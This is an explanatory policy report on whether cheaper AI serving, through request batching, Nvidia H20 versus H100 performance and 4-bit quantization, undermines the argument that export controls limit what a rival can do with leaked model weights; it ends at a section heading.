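# Falling AI serving costs and the case for chip export controls

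## Why chips are said to matter even when model weights leak

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. One argument for the restrictions is that a rival who steals or otherwise obtains a leading American AI model can make only limited use of it without enough chips, because running it for millions of people takes a very large number of them. The strength of this argument depends on how many chips a model needs, and engineers keep finding ways to run models on fewer.

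### Models, weights and chips

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers find the weights by training the model. Software feeds it an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training takes large clusters of specialized chips, but the product is a file, and whoever has the file can run the model.

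Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model processes the user's prompt and generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. Every token requires a new round of arithmetic with the weights. Serving means running inference for many users or software agents at once. A developer trains a model roughly once but pays for inference with every answer, so spending on chips grows with use. Compute is the total capacity of a set of AI chips.

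US export controls restrict China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, as well as Chinese chip designers' use of leading foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. The limits change often. Since January, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department has reviewed Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. In November, a rule from the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), extended the controls to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in third countries. The rule also removed the January 2025 export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

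### The argument in four steps

Call the developer that trained a model, and that has many advanced chips, the owner. Call an actor who has a copy of the weights without having trained the model, and who has few advanced chips, the holder. The inference-based argument for chip controls then goes as follows:

1. Weights can leak. They are a file, and a hacker or an insider can copy it.
2. Wide use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many advanced chips.
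3. Export controls limit how many of those chips the holder can get.
4. So the holder gains less from the weights than the owner does.

The conclusion is a comparison. It allows that the holder gains something, perhaps a lot, and it leaves open how large the difference is.

Some Chinese companies have been unable to fully serve their own models, which is evidence that wide use takes many chips. Zhipu AI released the weights of its GLM 4.7 model for anyone to download, then had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. Zhipu ran short of machines even though it had the weights and the engineers who had produced them. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has also had frequent spells of degraded service. However, a sign-up cap is evidence of a shortage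 at one moment, and a company can get out of a shortage by serving its model more efficiently as well as by buying chips.

### Total compute as the lasting advantage

In RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this mattered less than it seemed. He saw total compute as the lasting American advantage, because the United States has far more AI chips, and better ones, regardless of who has the best model.

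Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or many units of each, and it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. Similarly, a country with limited compute can put enough of it into one training run to produce a competitive model, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The shortage instead limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how widely they can deploy the results.

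Heim also compares AI systems to remote employees. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so the United States, with roughly ten times China's capacity, could employ proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. The chart beside the text gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, which is closer to six to one. Heim argues that the advantage from the extra workers compounds over time into a wider economic lead.

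Heim was writing about Chinese companies that train their own models, but a company using a stolen model would face the same shortage of chips. The claim is also broader than the four-step argument because it covers chips used for experiments and training as well as for serving, so cheaper serving weakens only part of it. Heim has been more tentative about serving. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim asked whether China had enough compute to deploy models at scale once people there used them heavily, and left the question open.

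### A stolen model in a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft of this sort in detail. It is a month-by-month scenario of how AI development might go, with invented events informed by trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. They take a file of about 3 terabytes in small fragments from some 25 servers, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours.

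By August DeepCent has tested the stolen model, deployed it and trained it further. Its research still moves half as fast as OpenBrain's, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's AI compute, almost all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. The compute gap, meaning the total AI chip capacity of the model owner's side divided by that of the side holding the stolen copy, is therefore two between the companies and seven between the countries. The White House in the story has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centers, which would raise the gap between the companies to five.

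DeepCent has fewer chips, and they are also weaker on average and of mixed types, which strains the networks that connect them. Many cannot use Nvidia's software, according to a note to *AI 2027* that describes these problems. *AI 2027* predicts that the problems other than chip numbers will fade fast, because fixing them mostly takes effort and testing, which the stolen model is good at. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its hardware almost as fully as the Americans use theirs, but the theft cannot supply it with more hardware.

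The episode illustrates Heim's view better than the narrower argument about serving. OpenBrain has moved on to a stronger model, Agent-3, by August, so chips cannot fully explain the difference in pace. Running the model also takes up little of anyone's compute. OpenBrain uses 6% of its chips to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 as programmers and researchers, and 25% for experiments. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, projects a similar pattern for the end of 2027, with 5-10% for running the AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating synthetic training data. Generating data is itself inference, so the share that goes to running models is larger than the 6% suggests. But if DeepCent divides its chips in roughly the same way, most of its deficit would remain even if running its AI researchers took no compute.

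*AI 2027* also includes an estimate that complicates the conclusion that a thief gains less from a model than its owner does. An earlier model, Agent-1, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster, and the writers estimate that stealing it would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. Relative to where each side started, the thief would gain almost as much as the owner, likely because running a staff of AI researchers needs only a small share of either side's chips. The owner would stay ahead in absolute terms because its research was already faster.

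This argument never covered uses that need only a few running copies of a model. In the scenario, officials fear what terrorists could do with the weights of Agent-3-mini, a small model that gives amateurs instructions for making a biological weapon. A shortage of chips would hardly slow those terrorists down.

### The objection from falling costs

The number of chips needed for wide use of a given capability can change over time. If it keeps falling, someone with a fixed stock of hardware can use the capability more and more, and the premise that wide use takes many chips weakens even if the controls work perfectly.

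Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a general form of this objection. It argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated because developers now also improve AI through more efficient algorithms, better model design and inference optimization, which make it faster and cheaper without much more computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, which used better memory management and synthetic data to release a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Chatham House also criticizes the controls on other grounds, chiefly that smuggling undermines them, but concedes that they limit Chinese companies' compute.

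The objection is plausible, but it depends on how quickly things change, and Chatham House doesn't estimate that. The DeepSeek example is also a little off the point, because DeepSeek built a new model that was cheap, which doesn't show whether a thief could make somebody else's expensive model cheap. Chatham House and Heim both think a great deal depends on how widely a country uses AI, but they disagree about whether chips will keep limiting that use.

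Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from an American developer that competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, argues that algorithmic improvements multiply compute but cannot substitute for it. Finding those improvements also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* goes further and lists China's efficiency at inference among the reasons for stricter controls. This makes some sense, because a company that runs models efficiently gets more out of every additional chip.

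Falling costs weaken the argument much more when the holder of leaked weights wants a fixed amount of use than when it wants to keep up with the model's owner. The reply is right that if every chip in the world does five times as much work, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. But suppose an intelligence agency wants to run 100,000 AI agents at once and its chips can support 20,000. After a fivefold gain in efficiency, it can run all 100,000, even if the other side now runs a million.

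### Three costs that move differently

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to any of three quantities, and someone with stolen weights benefits more from a fall in some than in others.

The fixed-weights cost is the cost of running one particular model, whose weights change little or not at all. It falls with engineering improvements such as better serving software or storing the same weights in less memory. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost at which any model reaches a given level of performance. It falls for the same reasons, and also when somebody trains a smaller model that performs equally well. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best model available at the time. It can rise while the other two fall, because developers may make the best model larger or run it for longer on each task.

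An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can drift. Today's best model, A, does a certain task for $1, and the holder, who has a copy of A, has enough chips for 1,000 such tasks an hour. Over the following year engineers halve the cost of running A. Another developer releases a smaller model, B, which does the task just as well for 10 cents. The owner brings out a better model, C, which costs $2 a task. If cost is proportional to chip time, the holder's unchanged stock of chips could then do this much:

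| Cost | Today | A year later | Tasks an hour on the holder's chips, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weights (running A) | $1.00 | $0.50 | 2,000 |
| Fixed-capability (cheapest model as good as A, now B) | $1.00 | $0.10 | 10,000 |
| Frontier (best model, now C) | $1.00 | $2.00 | 500 |

Someone who holds only A's weights can get the halving in cost, given competent engineers, but the tenfold fall requires B or a model like it. If B's developer has published its weights, the holder can download them, but so can everyone else, which leaves the stolen copy of A worth very little. To match the owner's best work, the holder needs to steal or train C, and even then the same chips complete half as many tasks as they did with A a year earlier.

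## What determines the number of chips needed to serve a model

The number of chips needed to serve a model depends on the model's size, how many requests arrive at once and how quickly users expect answers. It also depends on how much memory the chips have, how fast they read it, how fast they do arithmetic and how fast they exchange data with each other. A chip that is weak in one of these respects can still be useful for serving. This matters for export controls because Nvidia designed a chip for China that is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory.

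### A reference model and its memory

American developers keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so the calculations here use DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, or individual weights, and that each token uses 37 billion of them, called the active parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that most of it consists of small blocks called experts. Each of the main layers sends a token to 8 of its 256 experts, plus one that every token uses.

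Frontier models are probably larger than DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI guesses in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A stolen frontier model would therefore likely need more chips to serve than DeepSeek-V3 does.

All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. The space they take depends on how many bits the operator uses for each parameter. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, and an H20, Nvidia's chip for China, has 96 GB.

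| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | H20s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 | 4 |

These minimums leave little or no room for users' requests. Still, a thief who only wants to run one copy needs very little hardware. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with one consumer graphics chip, priced at about $10,000 in total. The large chip numbers in the export-control argument come from serving many requests at once.

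### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,192 tokens, about as long as a long magazine article. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all of these tokens in parallel. They also save some intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache, so that later steps can look back at the prompt without recomputing it. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

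> operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 74 billion operations per token and about 606 trillion for the prompt. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates that sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about 38 milliseconds to do this. The chips also have to read the weights from memory, but only once for the whole prompt. With 8-bit weights that takes about 13 milliseconds and can overlap with the arithmetic, so arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes.

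In the second stage, decode, the model writes the answer token by token. Each token takes only 74 billion operations, but the chips must read the active weights again each time because their arithmetic circuits can hold only a tiny part of the model at once. The active weights take up 37 GB at 8 bits per weight. Sixteen H100s need at least 0.7 milliseconds to read them and about 0.002 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

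Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from this simple model:

> time per decode step ≈ the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. The formula takes the larger of the two times because a chip can load the next weights while it computes with the current ones. The bytes read include the KV cache, which in DeepSeek-V3 takes about 70 KB per earlier token.

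Unlike the simple formula, Erdil's full model includes the time chips spend exchanging results. For a single request, this can be most of the total time. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s would need at least 4.9 milliseconds per token, which limits them to about 205 tokens per second. Communication delays between chips account for 4 of those milliseconds and reading weights for only 0.6, so faster memory would help little.

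### Why servers group requests

Servers process many requests together in a batch so that the arithmetic circuits don't sit idle. A chip can read a weight from memory once and use it for every request in the batch that needs it. In a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters, serving a batch of 100 requests takes no more weight reads than serving one, so the number of weight reads per token falls a hundredfold.

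Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less at first, because different requests need different experts. By Liu's formula, which assumes that tokens are routed to experts at random, a batch of 64 requests needs about 87% of the experts. The chips then read roughly 590 GB per step, or 9 GB per request, compared with 37 GB for a request on its own. With 670 requests, they read nearly the whole model at each step, or 1 GB per request.

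A larger batch stops helping once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point, adding requests makes everyone wait longer without producing more tokens per second. If weights are all that matters, the crossover comes at:

> crossover batch ≈ (arithmetic speed ÷ memory bandwidth) × (bytes of weights ÷ operations per token)

The first ratio depends on the chip and is about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20. For DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit weights, the crossover therefore comes at about 5,400 requests on H100s and 670 on H20s. A dense model would reach it at about 295 requests on H100s and 37 on H20s.

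Batching gives an advantage to operators with many users, but only up to a point. The KV caches for a batch of 5,400 requests, each with 8,192 tokens of context, take up about 3,100 GB. Together with one copy of the weights, they would fill the memory of about 47 H100s. An operator with ten chips cannot run a batch that large, but one with a few thousand can run many. An operator with thousands of chips would therefore be nearly as efficient per chip as a much larger one, provided it had enough requests to fill its batches.

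### How the H20 compares with the H100

The first US chip controls limited arithmetic speed and the links between chips, according to ChinaTalk, and Nvidia designed chips to comply with the limits then in force. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's 1,979 trillion. But it reads 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100's 3.35.

The simple formula gives the following ideal decode speeds for sixteen chips of either kind with 8-bit weights. The formula leaves out the KV cache, the arithmetic that goes with it, and communication between chips.

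| Requests in the batch | H100: time per step | H100: tokens per second per chip | H20: time per step | H20: tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.5 ms | 1,300 | 10.5 ms | 1,500 |
| 670 | 12.5 ms | 3,300 | 10.5 ms | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 12.5 ms | 10,000 | 31 ms | 4,000 |
| 5,400 | 12.6 ms | 27,000 | 84 ms | 4,000 |

In batches of up to about 670 requests, the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100, because both chips spend each step reading memory and the H20 reads it faster. ChinaTalk reports that the H20 has 20% more peak tokens per second than the H100. This matches the difference in memory bandwidth, so it should hold only when memory is the bottleneck. With very large batches, the H100 produces almost seven times as many tokens per second as the H20. The H20 is also at its worst in prefill, where sixteen H20s take 256 milliseconds to process the 8,192-token prompt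 that sixteen H100s process in 38 milliseconds.

Real servers get much less out of either chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek averaged 1,850 tokens per second in decode on each H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports about 2,800 per H100. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group got up to 714 from an H20. The comparison is rough because the prompts and time limits differed, but in these tests an H20 produced between a quarter and two fifths as many tokens per second as an H100-class chip. That is well above the 15% expected from its arithmetic speed and well below the 120% expected from its memory.

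One reason the H20 falls short is attention, the part of the model that draws on information from earlier tokens. Each request has its own KV cache, so batching does not share the work of attention across requests as it does for the weights. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache heavily, which requires extra arithmetic. At a context of about 8,000 tokens, attention takes about 147 billion operations per token, twice as many as the weights do. When Liu includes these operations, the H20's crossover drops from 670 requests to about 225.

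Other models suit the H20 better. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese developer StepFun, estimates ideal costs from cloud prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. At 8,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3's attention costs 5.4 cents per million tokens on the H800 and 12.8 cents on the H20. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which has a larger cache but needs less arithmetic, is cheaper on the H20, at 5.4 cents compared with 13.5 on the H800. StepFun made these estimates to promote its own design, but they follow directly from the chips' specifications. A stolen model might therefore be badly matched to the thief's chips, since its developer designed it with other hardware in mind.

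The H20's strength at decode also affects how to measure the compute gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its 8-bit arithmetic speed alone, so an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, even if it does two or three times that fraction of an H100's decode work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

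However, a better measure doesn't necessarily favor China. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li combined this index with chip sales data and found that world capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This suggests that newer chips have improved more at inference than in arithmetic speed. Nvidia's GB200, for example, reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, twice as much as the H20.

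### Why fast answers take more chips

Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that all users receive. Filling every batch to the crossover maximizes throughput, but smaller batches finish each step sooner. Speed matters because people don't like to wait, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a row may need each step to be quick. In a smaller batch, however, fewer requests share the work of reading the weights.

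Ant Group sells inference at three speeds, so its measurements show this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, on groups of sixteen H20s, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. The last column below applies their batch sizes to the earlier example of an intelligence agency that wants to run 100,000 agents at once.

| Time limit per token | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip | H20s to decode for 100,000 agents |
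|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 2,100 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 3,100 |
| 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 8,300 |

The fastest service runs each agent a little more than twice as fast as the slowest but needs four times as many chips, so each token takes about 1.7 times as much chip time. Ant Group also runs two eight-chip servers for prefill alongside each group of sixteen decode chips, which doubles the totals to between about 4,200 and 16,700 chips.

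This is a small amount of hardware for a state. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024. A frontier model would probably need more chips per agent, and agents often work with contexts much longer than 4,000 tokens, but the agency's plan would still be possible unless it had underestimated the number of chips by a large factor. Serving hundreds of millions of people would take far more chips.

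The chip time needed per token rises steeply as the speed for each user nears its maximum. In Erdil's model, 54 H100s can serve DeepSeek-V3 to 247 users at 116 tokens per second each, or about 530 tokens per second per chip. The maximum speed is 215 tokens per second, which takes 14 chips working on a single request. This is less than twice as fast but uses about 35 times as much chip time per token. Both figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

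Adding more chips does not raise the speed indefinitely, because the chips have to exchange more data. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In every layer, the chips send each token to its experts and collect the results. Over ordinary 400-gigabit network links, this takes about 15 milliseconds per token across the model's 61 layers, so no user can get more than 67 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic takes no extra time. With the faster links inside a rack of 72 GB200s, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Controls on the links between chips can therefore limit how fast a model answers even where memory is plentiful.

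Good engineering can offset some of this for a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second for one request on a server of H20s with enlarged memory, compared with a reported 384 on Nvidia's much newer B300. But a server working on only one request produces little output for its cost. An organization with few chips would do better to give its agents jobs that can run slowly, such as searching a large codebase overnight.

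### From one rack to the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses the same reasoning to estimate how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all served Kimi K2.6. There were 3.4 million of these chips, in racks of 72.

The calculation starts with a single GB200 rack and requests that have 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. With 4-bit weights, the model takes up 500 GB. The rack reads this in 0.87 milliseconds, so writing 1,000 tokens takes 868 milliseconds of weight reading, which the whole batch shares. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading its own KV cache. Arithmetic for prefill and decode together takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Servers can do the arithmetic for one batch's prompts while they read memory for another batch's answers, so for a batch of B requests:

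> time per batch ≈ the larger of (868 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B) milliseconds

The two are equal at a batch of about 870 requests, and a larger one brings no further gain. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, they are equal at only 130 requests, because attention takes up more of the arithmetic.

Actual servers do worse than this, so Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With speculative decoding included, these corrections cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Multiplying by the number of racks, and treating the GB300s in the same way, gives these totals:

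| Prompt and answer length | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The same hardware thus produces 40 times as many tokens with short prompts as with very long ones. Any claim about how many users or agents a stock of chips can support needs to state the context length. The same stock can support far fewer coding agents working on large projects, which need long contexts, than chatbot users.

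Epoch AI's totals depend on several simplifications. The chips it counts make up only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, but it assumes they spend all their time serving one model, with none left for training or experiments. It also treats each request as a single exchange, although in a longer conversation servers can reuse the stored cache instead of processing the same text again. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that 56% of prompt tokens were already stored on DeepSeek's servers. Leaving out this reuse makes the estimate too low for agents that keep returning to the same material. However, most of the benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrections may not carry over to full racks.

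Epoch AI projects that capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. The projection holds the model and the serving methods fixed, so it leaves out any gains from running the same weights with fewer bits, a smaller cache or better software.

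## Quantization: storing and computing with fewer bits

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. It is a retrofit, a change that makes an already-trained model cheaper to run with little or no further training, so someone with stolen weights can use it as well as the developer can. It can shrink a model to about a quarter of its original size, but the number of chips needed often falls by less, and how much it falls depends on which chips the operator has.

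### Rounding a block of weights

Developers commonly train models with 16-bit weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting a model to 4 bits means rounding every weight to one of 16 values. Software does this in small blocks, so that the 16 values suit the weights in each block. The basic method, as described by Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, is:

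> scale = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 15
>
> code = (weight − smallest weight) ÷ scale, rounded to a whole number

If a block of six weights ranges from −0.30 to 0.45, dividing that range of 0.75 into 15 equal steps gives a scale of 0.05. To restore a weight, the software multiplies its code by the scale and adds the smallest weight, −0.30.

| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
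|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Restored weight | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.025, half the scale. But one unusually large number makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. If the last weight were 4.50 instead of 0.45, the scale would be 0.32, and −0.11, 0.02 and 0.08 would all round to 0.02.

Smaller blocks limit this damage, but they need more scales, which also take up memory. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores one 8-bit scale for each block of 16 numbers. This comes to 4.5 bits per number, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its own models. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would take up 377 GB instead of 336 GB and would still fit on five H100s or four H20s. A competing format, MXFP4, has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

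Much of the early research on 4-bit weights focused on how to round them better. GPTQ, from 2022, rounds weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors. AWQ, from 2023, protects the weights that multiply the largest activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. The choice between them now matters little. When Kurtić and colleagues compared them on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, AWQ led by less than half a point on academic benchmarks, and GPTQ led by 0.8 and 2.9 points on chat and coding tasks.

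### Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic

Weight-only quantization leaves the activations at 16 bits. The chip reads the quantized weights from memory but expands them to 16 bits before multiplying, because GPUs need both inputs of a multiplication in the same precision (Kumar, Ankner et al., *Scaling Laws for Precision*, 2024). This saves memory and memory bandwidth but no arithmetic. Quantizing the activations too lets the chip multiply in the lower precision, which also saves arithmetic if the chip has circuits for it. Operators can also quantize the KV cache, which matters most with long contexts.

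In quantization-aware training, developers simulate low-precision rounding while the model trains, so that the weights adapt to it. The finished model is more accurate than one quantized to the same number of bits after training, but it takes up just as much memory. The method also doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed for training.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit weights, so converting it to 4 bits halves its size instead of quartering it. The next table applies the simple decode formula to sixteen H20s and shows tokens per second per chip. It again leaves out attention and communication between chips.

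| Requests in the batch | 8-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 430 | 870 | 870 |
| 256 | 1,500 | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| 670 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

In small batches, halving the size of the weights doubles the output. At 670 requests per batch, arithmetic becomes the limit, and smaller weights no longer increase the output. Ordinary weight-only quantization even halves the output at that point, because it computes in 16 bits, which the H20 does at half its 8-bit speed.

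Smaller weights also leave more memory for users' requests. With 8-bit weights, 97 GB of the 768 GB on eight H20s remain for KV caches, enough for about 170 requests of 8,192 tokens each. With 4-bit weights, 432 GB remain, enough for about 750 requests. Throughput rises much less, from about 900 to at most 1,300 tokens per second per chip, because at this context length the H20's arithmetic speed soon becomes the limit. The gain is clearest when memory alone determines how many chips a job needs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the Beam model can handle a context of a million tokens on four chips, while the 16-bit version needs eight.

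Measurements on real servers fit this picture. Kurtić and colleagues ran the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on H100s and compared it with the 16-bit original across seven kinds of task:

| Format | Chips, one query at a time | Fall in cost per query, one at a time | Rise in throughput, many queries on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8 instead of 16 | 3.2-fold | 3.0-fold |
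| 4-bit weights only | 4 instead of 16 | 5.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

The cost of single queries fell proportionally more than the number of bits, partly because the model needed fewer chips, which have less data to exchange. But on a busy server, nearly all of the gain came from going from 16 bits to 8. An operator with an 8-bit model and enough users to fill large batches would gain almost nothing on these chips by switching to 4-bit weights.

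### How much accuracy quantization costs

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Llama 3.1. They found no meaningful loss with 8-bit floating-point weights and activations. With 4-bit weights, the largest model kept 98.9% of its average score on a set of hard academic benchmarks and the smallest kept 96.1%. They tested contexts up to 128,000 tokens only on the two smaller models, whose scores fell by one to two points out of about 83.

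Reasoning models are a harder test because rounding errors can build up over their long workings. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Huawei's research lab, tested models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows how many points the average score changed with the best rounding method for each format. The 16-bit versions scored 48.7 and 74.5.

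| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, activations and cache | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 4-bit weights only | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 3-bit weights only | −10.7 | −3.2 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | −10.3 | −2.3 |

The small gains at 8 bits are probably noise. With everything at 4 bits, the larger model lost 4.2 points on problems from a hard mathematics competition and nothing on primary-school arithmetic, so an average over easy tests can hide the loss. Liu and colleagues also found that QwQ, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, generally lost more than a model of the same size that had learned by imitating a stronger one. Frontier models may also lose more, because developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Overly aggressive rounding also made models write longer answers, which offsets some of the saving.

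Results with 4-bit weights and activations have improved since then. Nvidia briefly trained the 4-bit versions of its Nemotron 3.5 models to imitate the 16-bit originals. The released version kept a median of 99.5% of the original's accuracy over 35 benchmarks, with the cache at 8 bits. A holder of a stolen model could do the same, using that model as the teacher. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that 4-bit activations lowered the average score of a 375-billion-parameter model, which already had 4-bit weights, by another 0.74 points over three benchmarks. The developers accepted this loss in return for faster arithmetic, but they caution that tests with short contexts don't establish accuracy at the longest contexts the model can serve.

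The evidence on agents is weaker. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) describes four comparisons of 4-bit and 16-bit attention on programming and command-line tasks, one of which used all 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It calls the comparisons exploratory because hardware and arithmetic varied between them. Two also counted only tasks that both versions completed, which could hide cases where a quantized agent got stuck. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has many chances to go wrong, so a loss of half a percent on short questions could be larger on agent tasks.

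### Heavily trained models

Kumar and colleagues found a reason to expect quantization to get harder over time. They trained 465 small language models on different amounts of text, rounded the weights afterwards and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The increase in error (the loss) followed this formula:

> added loss ≈ C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on how many tokens the model saw per parameter. It also grows exponentially as P falls. Past a certain point, more training data makes the quantized model worse even though it improves the original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight,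 so changing the weights does more harm. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion independently.

The formula came from small models, with at most 220 million parameters and 26 billion training tokens, and the largest model used to check it had 1.7 billion parameters. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed six openly documented training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion tokens. They found that rounding error grew mostly for reasons other than the amount of training data. In one of the models, SmolLM3, the error from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the weights. In a controlled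 experiment with a small model, runs of 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended with about the same rounding error.

This makes it less likely that training on more data alone will make future models hard to quantize. Developers can also reduce quantization error by changing the learning-rate schedule or averaging several versions of the weights. Someone with a stolen copy can't change how the model was trained, but the results for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron suggest that large models tolerate 4-bit weights well anyway.

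### Which chips can compute in 4 bits

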